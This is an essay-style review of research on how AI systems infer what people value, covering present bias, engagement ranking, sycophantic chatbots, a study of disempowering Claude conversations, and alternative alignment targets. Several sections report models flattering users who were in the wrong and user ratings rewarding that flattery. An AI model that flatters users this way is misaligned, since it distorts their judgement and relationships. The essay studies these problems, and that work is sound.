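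The right help depends on the explanation. If Ana values the chat, the assistant should leave her bedtime alone, though it could offer to move her morning work to the afternoon. If she has present bias, she already knows what tomorrow will be like, so a reminder will only make her feel guilty, but setting a stopping time in advance might help. If she is mistaken, she needs the facts, such as how many pages she wrote after late nights and after early ones. In that case she would see no point in a stopping time and would probably switch it off.

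A few observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Choosing tonight's stopping time at breakfast | Asking for a limit | Seeing what late nights do to her writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the chat | Picks a late one | Has no reason to | Keeps chatting |
| Has present bias | Picks eleven | Does so if she foresees the lapse | Keeps chatting |
| Expects to wake rested | Picks a late one | Has no reason to | Goes to bed |

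A request for a limit, like Beth's detour round the doughnut shop, is strong evidence of present bias. Not asking for one is much weaker evidence against it, just as not staking money on a resolution is.

None of these observations is conclusive. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. It estimates a 20% chance that Ana would pick eleven at breakfast if she values the chat, 90% if she has present bias and 30% if she is mistaken. When she picks eleven, the probability of present bias rises to 0.9/(0.2 + 0.9 + 0.3), or 64%. The assistant then shows her the record of her writing, and she stays up anyway. If the chances of that were 90%, 80% and 20% under the same three explanations, in order, the probability of present bias rises to 75%, and there is still a 19% chance that she simply values the chat.

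These percentages are invented, and a real assistant would need a source for them. They also assume that Ana is trying to get what she wants. If she wanted to be exhausted but acted against that wish, she would still pass every test for present bias. The explanations can be true together. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that real people depart from ideal choice in many ways at once. Ana may both underestimate tomorrow's tiredness and give it too little weight. If so, she needs the facts as well as the stopping time.

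### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can cause harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to a craving for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so she can write it again.

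Shah and his co-authors trained a neural network to imitate the planner, to see whether a system could learn the biases instead. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the system already knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

The experiments used simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. Each system inferred a person's goals and was scored on the share of the available reward it would collect by pursuing them. On average across twelve kinds of simulated people, a system that assumed perfect rationality scored 67%, and one that assumed random mistakes scored 80%. A system that learned how the people planned scored 90% when it knew some of their goals and about 86% when it knew none. Without known goals, its network had to start out imitating a rational planner, or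 the score fell below 3%.

The weakness was that the network plans only approximately. For a simulated person with no bias, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning them. The exact planner, which assumed nearly rational behaviour, beat a learned one by 96% to 91% on simulated people who were naive about their present bias. When those people also acted partly at random, the exact planner fell to 48% and the learned one reached 98.5%.

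The grids also made inference easier. Shah and his co-authors suspect that assuming rationality often worked because the simulated people eventually reached the best square, which revealed its location. By contrast, Ana may not have got what she wanted on any of the nights in her record.

Knowing some of a person's goals in advance is harder outside a simulation. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, but someone still has to supply the rewards for the training examples. As Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, experimenters who wanted to know a volunteer's true goals would have to infer them from what she does or says, using their own assumptions about her biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment wouldn't reveal it.

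### When a lapse is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore also used simulations. They found, to their surprise, that a system with the right model of a person's bias can learn more about her goals from her biased behaviour than it would from rational behaviour.

In one test, a simulated driver had one of four possible sets of priorities. A driver who planned well ahead merged between two other cars whatever his priorities were. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. After watching the short-sighted driver, the system typically gave his true priorities a probability of about one half. After watching the driver who planned ahead, it gave the true priorities a probability of one quarter, no better than guessing.

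The same can happen with Ana. Suppose the chat is worth 6 to her, and the tiredness it causes takes away 10 on an ordinary day and 14 on a day when she meets her supervisor. Without present bias, she goes to bed on time every night, and the system can infer only that both losses are above 6. If present bias makes her give the next day's tiredness half its weight, she chats before ordinary days, since 5 is less than 6, and goes to bed on time before meetings, since 7 is more. A system that accounts for the halving can infer that the loss is less than 12 on ordinary days and more than 12 on meeting days.

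A system that models Ana as rational will infer from the same nights that the harm of ordinary tiredness to her is less than 6, which is false. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random error could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the random-error model. So finding out whether Ana has present bias or a false belief is more useful than measuring either one precisely. Chan and colleagues haven't tested any of this on real people, whose biases aren't known in advance.

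### Language models as a source of assumptions

If people share assumptions about one another's motives, their writing should contain many of them, and a language model trained on that writing might supply information about motives that behaviour can't. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried a version of this in *From Weights to Words*. They point out that anyone who hears that a student chose Brown over Penn State will think of small classes as a possible reason, but not alphabetical order. A standard statistical model has no built-in assumptions about which of these reasons is more plausible.

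Researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition. They did the same for films. About 450 people then made 20 choices in each domain, and the researchers fitted each person's preferences using only the ten dimensions. The fitted preferences predicted choices not used in the fitting better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

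Some participants could also correct what the system had inferred about them. For dilemmas, this improved the predictions by a further 2.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the form of correction. For films, rating each inference on a five-level scale added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences added nothing. Participants preferred the profile that used their corrections even where it predicted no better. So if Ana's assistant suggests that she has trouble resisting late conversations and she agrees, her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

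Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted choices but didn't ask whether any of them were lapses. In the film study, people said which film they would rather watch "right now", so someone who would pick a comedy for tonight but a documentary for next week would appear to prefer comedies. The prediction that Ana will chat at midnight is correct under all three explanations. A language model would have to propose temptations and false beliefs as well as wants, and its proposals would reflect the text it learned from. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

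A language model could still help by suggesting explanations that nobody had listed. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a study of robots that learn from a few demonstrations, notes that earlier methods usually consider only a fixed set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It instead uses small programs that can describe subgoals, their order and constraints. The three explanations of Ana's late nights are also a fixed set. Perhaps her neighbours play music until one and she talks to the assistant because she can't sleep anyway. Then neither a stopping time nor a chart of her writing would help her, and the assistant would do better to suggest earplugs.

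## What systems learn from engagement and approval

A video service can record how long Ana watches and show her more of whatever kept her watching, without any information about why she stays up. A chatbot's developers can similarly collect thumbs-up ratings and train the model toward the answers that earn them. Both methods treat what Ana does in the moment as evidence of what is good for her. The system then acts on that evidence, so a wrong inference from one night affects what she sees later.

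### Chips, salad and time on the platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problems with learning from engagement would remain even if a platform cared only about its users. People often blame these problems on advertising, since a platform that sells it profits from long sessions whether or not viewers benefit. The paper's analogy for the platform is a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but a guest who finishes the chips may either love them or be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

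Their model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a reflective part, system 2. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, a session goes like this:

1. The user watches an item, which takes time worth W to her elsewhere.
2. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, and she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
3. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.
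4. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, the chance that it still wants more is q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

If system 1 had no influence, she would watch 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. A longer session would then mean a happier user, and a platform would be right to aim for one. With system 1 involved, she watches another p/(1 − p) items on average after she has had enough. It follows that a session is worth

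(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a video is worth 2 to Ana and the time it takes is worth 1. The platform can offer videos that are harder to stop watching, which raises p, or videos that stay worthwhile for longer, which raises q.

| Selection | p | q | Videos per session | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | +4 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | +9 |
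| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 if she came | −4 |

The second and third selections both lengthen her sessions, but one more than doubles what she gets from a visit and the other removes most of it. A platform that tests them and judges them by session length concludes that she likes both better than the original. If the platform keeps raising p, her sessions grow to nearly ten videos, and once p passes 5/6, a visit does her more harm than good. System 2 can't reliably end a session, but it can refuse to start one, so she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who publicly quit a platform are often among its heaviest users.

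Whether engagement is a good guide therefore depends on the content a platform has to choose from, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its content manifold. They identify the kinds of manifold for which the most engaging content isn't the best for users. A platform can't tell from session lengths which kind it has, although they think even a small amount of other data could help. The effect of features such as autoplay also depends on the content. They would do more harm with content that, like chips, is hard to stop consuming than with content that is more like salad.

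In the model, only system 2's preferences count as the user's own. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that they side with the long-run self. This seems right for Ana's videos, because she thinks she should be asleep at midnight, both at the time and at breakfast. It would be wrong for Owen if his plan to give up coaching is the mistake, because the model would treat every evening with his team as wasted.

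### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Ana might try to train the platform by skipping what she will regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much restraint this takes. It models the interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which users first commit to a strategy and the algorithm then responds. For each item the algorithm offers, the user's system 2 decides whether to accept it, and system 1 decides how long the user stays with it. The algorithm tries to maximize engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each acceptance or refusal.

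In one of Shirali's examples, a woman opens a music service while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and once they start, she lets them play.

Suppose the singer's songs hold her for 10 steps on average and calm music for 2. If she accepts everything, the algorithm gets the most steps by always offering the singer. If she always accepts calm music but accepts the singer only with probability f, the algorithm averages 10f steps from offering the singer and 2 from offering calm music. Calm music yields more only if 10f is less than 2, so she must accept the singer less than one time in five. Accepting one time in four already takes a good deal of restraint, but the algorithm would still average 2.5 steps from the singer and would keep offering it. If the songs held her for 40 steps, she would have to accept them less than one time in twenty.

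A user who refuses a recommendation gives up something she would have enjoyed, and the better recommendations come later. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. A user who looks further ahead than that can steer the algorithm toward what she values. The algorithm ends up steering any user who doesn't, because by her own short-sighted reckoning she is better off accepting what it offers.

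A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a song by the singer is worth 1 to the user and calm music is worth 3. The algorithm switches only after six refusals in a row, because the singer's fans also skip her songs sometimes. If the user refuses the songs, she gets nothing from the first six recommendations and 3 from each one after that. If she accepts them, she gets 1 every time. Let γ be the weight the user gives each recommendation relative to the one before. Refusing is better for the user only if 3γ⁶ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.83.

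Suppose there is also a button that gives her nothing and takes 0.5 in effort to press. If people who want the singer have no reason to press it, one press might give the algorithm as much information as six refusals. She can press it and still listen to the song, so she gets 0.5 once and 3 from then on. This is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.2. Shirali finds that a small signal that takes effort can greatly shorten the critical horizon, though it doesn't eliminate it.

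Steering the algorithm is probably harder for Ana than Shirali's game implies. Users in the game discount the future at a constant rate and keep to the strategy they choose. With present bias, Ana would sincerely plan to start refusing tomorrow, then put it off again. The algorithm's default also depends on what most users want, so if most want the singer, Ana has to do more to show that she doesn't.

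Shirali applies the argument to chatbots too. A therapy chatbot that mainly affirms its users may keep them talking while delaying their progress.

These results are theorems about simplified users. They prove that a platform with good intentions can make people worse off, and that correcting the platform can require more sacrifice than a user is willing to make. They can't show how often either happens.

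### What Twitter users said they wanted

If engagement is a poor guide, people should say they want something other than what an engagement ranking shows them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

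Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the comparison with the newest tweets helps isolate the effect of the engagement ranking. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They also made readers feel somewhat worse about that side.

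Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than when the newest tweets appear first. A company that measured only time spent would conclude that its users were getting what they wanted.

Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranking. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three, since a platform needs people to come back.

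Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline of the tweets each participant said they wanted most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views. Stated preferences have this weakness because of motivated reasoning. Someone who wants their side to be right may sincerely say that they value tweets that support it.

People may also give respectable answers in a survey, as Caplan would point out, and rating tweets one by one is different from scrolling through them normally. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences diverged for political tweets on one platform. It doesn't show which timeline would have left people better off after a year.

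### Being told that one was right

People approve of being told that they are right, so approval can be a misleading signal too, even if giving a rating takes more thought than spending time. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

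The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

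Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic reply differed from the others as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
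| Imagined dispute, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They trusted the advice less when they knew it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a human, but it changed their judgement of the dispute just as much. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

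Participants read either endorsement or criticism, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took these as agreement.

It's also unclear who was right in the real disputes. In an earlier preprint with the same title, which reported the live chat and one of the other experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because forum users had judged the person to be wrong, but the participants weren't defending their own actions.

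The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Tom needs this information when he asks for help with the message to his sister, but he can't notice that it's missing if he doesn't know it exists. He would probably rate the message highly and send it.

The experiments measured people's intentions just after they read a reply, and intentions generally change more than behaviour does. This limitation doesn't apply to the ratings, because developers train on the opinions people give right after reading a reply. In RLHF, if raters prefer answers that flatter them, the reward model gives those answers higher scores unless the developers correct for it.

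### A million and a half conversations

Cheng and colleagues chose who would be flattered, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

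They consider someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these and graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- Reality distortion: it is moderate if the assistant validates a questionable belief and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
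- Value judgement distortion: it is moderate if the user regularly asks the assistant to settle what is right and severe if she hands over moral judgement altogether.
- Action distortion: it is moderate if she delegates some significant decisions and severe if she delegates many, in different parts of her life.

Tom's conversation would probably count as moderate reality distortion if the assistant accepted his account and told him his sister was being unfair. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people think and feel.

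Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was less common, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. At these rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

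The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. About 50 users had sent messages the AI had written or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and regretted it. Some said the message "wasn't me". A similar number of users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts of reality. Most of these users expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money.

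User ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and in those where users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had apparently acted against their values, probably because those conversations often included expressions of regret. Users can't give a thumbs down for a false belief while they still hold it, as they can for a message they regret sending.

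This does not prove that training makes assistants worse in these ways. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model create 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each and scored them with a preference model, also called a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore didn't favour such answers, as users' ratings apparently did, but it didn't penalise them either.

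The study is observational, so it can't show what the same people would have done without the assistant. Someone who asks what to text her former partner might have written something worse herself. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same chat. They therefore think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. But the rates depend on imperfect classifiers. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but a conversation that a person would call mild could still be rated moderate.

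Regret isn't always a sign that someone acted against her values, either. A woman who sends a heartfelt message and gets a cruel reply may say that the message wasn't really her, even though it reflected her values. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether this was because the assistant changed, different people gave ratings, or users became more willing to confide in it.

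### Whether following the advice helps

Researchers can learn whether advice helps people only by contacting them again after they have had time to use it. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in a randomised trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships and received advice, while a control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

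Of the participants who received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice. When the model had access to a participant's personal details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Participants who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

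The trial found no sign of lasting harm either. Around 6% to 8% of participants got worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar in every group.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that an assistant serves people well if they act on its advice. They also seem to conflict with evidence that people often fail to do what they intend. But participants reported their own behaviour, and they may have said they followed the advice after taking only one small step, or because they thought the researchers expected it.

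The trial also didn't test the most worrying circumstances, since it involved a single conversation and a filter blocked potentially harmful messages. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than talking to nobody. And even if the average person with a career problem gained nothing, Ruth might benefit a great deal from advice that helped her face one frightening test result.

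People are selective about which AI advice they accept. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This is reassuring about poor arguments but less so about flattery, because a fluent model can give a user plausible reasons to think they deserve an apology.

Its advice can also be good. In two studies with 210 participants, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared language models' answers to questions about well-being with the top-voted advice on Reddit. Experts ranked the models' answers higher overall, and also for effectiveness and warmth. This is consistent with the finding that models side too readily with people in the wrong, because an assistant can give Ana excellent advice about sleep and still give Tom bad advice about his sister. But the experts, like the users, judged the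 text of the answers before anyone had tried the advice.

### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and other researchers at Google say these problems share a cause, the short time over which developers judge a model's answers. They use "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what people prefer in the moment and gives too little weight to later effects. They argue that immediate satisfaction is easy to record and reward, while the effects of using an assistant every day for a year are not. In their view, written principles don't solve the problem by themselves, because developers still mostly apply them to one answer at a time.

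The paper is a position supported by a review of other people's research, and it reports no new experiment. For each of four areas of life, it sets the immediate benefits of AI against possible long-term costs:

- Thinking and learning: AI saves effort and speeds up work, but people who rely on it may lose skills or never acquire them.
- Relationships: it offers company and a chance to practise hard conversations, but people may come to find human relationships too much effort.
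- Emotions: it gives comfort at any hour, but people may become dependent on it.
- Identity and agency: it lets people explore who they are without being judged, but they may stop trusting their own judgement.

The evidence for these harms varies. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost expertise. They also cite the experiments on sycophancy and the study of Claude conversations, which covered shorter periods. They acknowledge that some of their broader claims, such as that people will contribute less to shared knowledge, are still speculation.

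Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that training isn't the only cause of these risks and that sustained use can do people good. They cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Another study found that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI made people more confident when they had it with a person. Companions seem to help most when someone already has a moderate number of friends. AI tutors can also help students learn more if the designers make the students do some of the work. These gains are a reason not to assume that every satisfying conversation is bad for the user.

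The thesis is strongest as a criticism of what developers measure, since ratings given on the spot can't reflect what happens later. It is weaker as a prediction that users will be worse off, because none of the studies described here shows that a particular model behaviour causes lasting harm. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions within minutes, Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, and the British trial lasted a few weeks. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't settle the question, because people who are already lonely or anxious may use chatbots more.

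A longer study could also measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation platforms have moved beyond counting clicks, but often to measuring whether users keep coming back. An assistant that Ana talked to past midnight every night for a year would count as a success by that standard.

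## Alternative targets for alignment

People's words, choices and ratings can all mislead a system about what they value, so some researchers have proposed other targets for alignment. A system could follow what people would want if they were better informed, do what a good assistant owes them, or be guided by what they attend to when they choose well. It could also keep to standards that nobody's preferences can override, or to limits on how far it may change people.

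Most alignment research still works with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample probably exaggerates this, because it was drawn from papers that cite four influential works, three of which are about learning from human feedback or preferences. The labels are also partly subjective, since two readers of the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values.

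### What Ana would want if she knew more

Gabriel's fourth target, informed preferences, replaces what a person wants with what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone and called it coherent extrapolated volition. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, summarise it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. An assistant that serves one person can drop the collective part and aim for what Ana would want if she were more rational and knowledgeable.

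The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory behind such proposals in *On the limits of idealized values*. The theory holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts or reflecting at length. Her idealised self makes something good for her by valuing it, rather than discovering that it was already good. The theory, which had been Carlsmith's best guess about value, allows a person to be wrong about what she should want without requiring values to exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

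Idealisation works best when people are mistaken about means. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew that, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. Ana makes a similar mistake if she stays up because she expects to write well tomorrow. The assistant can predict what she would want if she knew how few pages she writes after a late night, and test that prediction by showing her the record. Tom would also send his sister a different message if he remembered the hospital trips he cancelled.

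Weakness of will is harder for idealisation to handle than missing information. A boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He badly doesn't want to, but if he could reflect dispassionately, he would want himself to do it. Carlsmith includes the case among those that make idealisation attractive, and few people would hesitate to help the dispassionate Ernesto get his way. But Ernesto already has all the facts. To get the right answer, idealisation must also make him dispassionate, and Carlsmith asks what justifies that: "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

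For Ernesto it hardly matters how we answer, because almost everything else he wants depends on his staying alive. Ana has less at stake. If she has present bias, more information won't help, because she already knows how tired she will be tomorrow. An assistant that imagines a calmer Ana and finds that she wants to sleep has only restated that Ana prefers sleep when she is calm. If she instead has two conflicting ends, such as company and rest, more information won't settle how much sleep a good conversation is worth. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks facts can't determine what we should want for its own sake should expect this.

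Full information is also a stranger requirement than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which could hold all that information, and calls him "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

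According to the theory, galaxy Joe is right, because Carlsmith would agree with him after the same improvements. But galaxy Joe may have become a stranger whose wishes Carlsmith has no more reason to follow than anyone else's. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Similarly, a galaxy-brained Ana might not care about the thesis or the sleep.

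### Which improvements count

Brainwashing changes what people value too, so a defender of idealised values has to say which changes are improvements. Carlsmith considers letting the person's present attitudes decide. But Ana's attitudes also conflict on this question, because she trusts calm reflection at breakfast and her feelings at midnight. Even if her attitudes agreed, she could be wrong about which kind of reflection to trust, and this version of the theory leaves no way to correct her.

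The alternative is to let an improved version of the person decide. This is circular, because someone must first know which improved version to ask, and many versions would approve of whatever process produced them. Carlsmith observes that if he could brainwash someone into wanting only paperclips, he could probably also make them see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

The result may also depend on the order of events. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist learns that it would convert him too, it is unclear whether his idealised self should have read it. Carlsmith also imagines a machine so pleasurable that its users come to think time in it is the highest good. For Ana, the question is whether her improved self has spent a year in late conversations with an assistant. If so, that self may know something about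 their value that Ana doesn't, or may just be used to them.

Carlsmith's last objection is that the theory makes people too passive about their own values. Suppose Ana believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She still has to decide what to do, and the theory can't help her, because its answer is whatever she decides. At some point she has to choose without consulting an idealised self. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

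A defender can reply that the target doesn't need to be exact, and Carlsmith takes this reply seriously. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Similarly, very few idealised versions of Ana would give up a degree for videos they didn't enjoy. A reader of his essay adds that people could idealise in small steps, approving each one before taking the next, and Carlsmith agrees that this is reasonable.

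An assistant can still use the small steps. It can correct one of Ana's beliefs, or ask her again after a night's sleep, and let the actual Ana respond. This addresses her mistakes about means and leaves her to settle the conflicts among her ends, whereas the full theory would have the assistant settle them by predicting the response of a person who will never exist.

### What a good assistant would do

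In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, rather than look for the right version of a person's wishes. They argue that preferences can't be the target for a system with broad duties, because they change over time and differ between contexts. A tool with a narrow task would follow the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

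The question is then how an assistant should treat Ana when she has told it about a June deadline and wants to chat at midnight. People have dealt with similar questions about tutors, secretaries and bartenders. A good assistant would probably keep talking for a while, mention the time once, and not message her at one in the morning to restart the conversation. It can do this without deciding whether she really prefers sleep. The answer can also depend on the product. If she had installed a study coach to protect her bedtime, she could reasonably expect it to be firmer.

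Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate and agree on these standards. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating have bad values, the standards they agree on may reflect those values. In Ana's case, for example, some companies profit from long conversations and many users enjoy flattery, so they might all agree that a good assistant is an agreeable one.

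The best reply Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could give is that people would be answering a different question. They argue that current training methods confuse people's judgements about whether an answer meets some standard with their overall preferences. Tom might prefer the message that takes his side and still admit that a good adviser would have asked about his sister. If so, developers could learn more by asking raters what a good adviser would do than by asking which answer they like.

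This seems promising, but the paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test the idea. Roles such as doctor and teacher also come with long-established expectations, while a general-purpose assistant may be Ana's editor in the afternoon and keep her company at night. A good editor and a good friend might treat her request differently.

### What people attend to when they choose well

A third approach keeps values as the target but has systems record them in more detail. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) borrows a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a practical condition,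 but she cares about the intimacy in itself, so only the second criterion is a value.

They built a procedure around this definition:

1. A participant reads a difficult question that somebody might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice because she is considering an abortion.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what matters in answering it. The result is a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to, such as whether the girl can find people with more life experience to talk to.
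3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.
4. The comparisons form a network called a moral graph, which developers could use as a training target.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants had not judged their own value the wisest. On the abortion question, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts. The researchers left training a model for later work.

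*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems, using "thick" models of value. These models record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. A list of preferences would show that someone puts their career before their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or because of social pressure.

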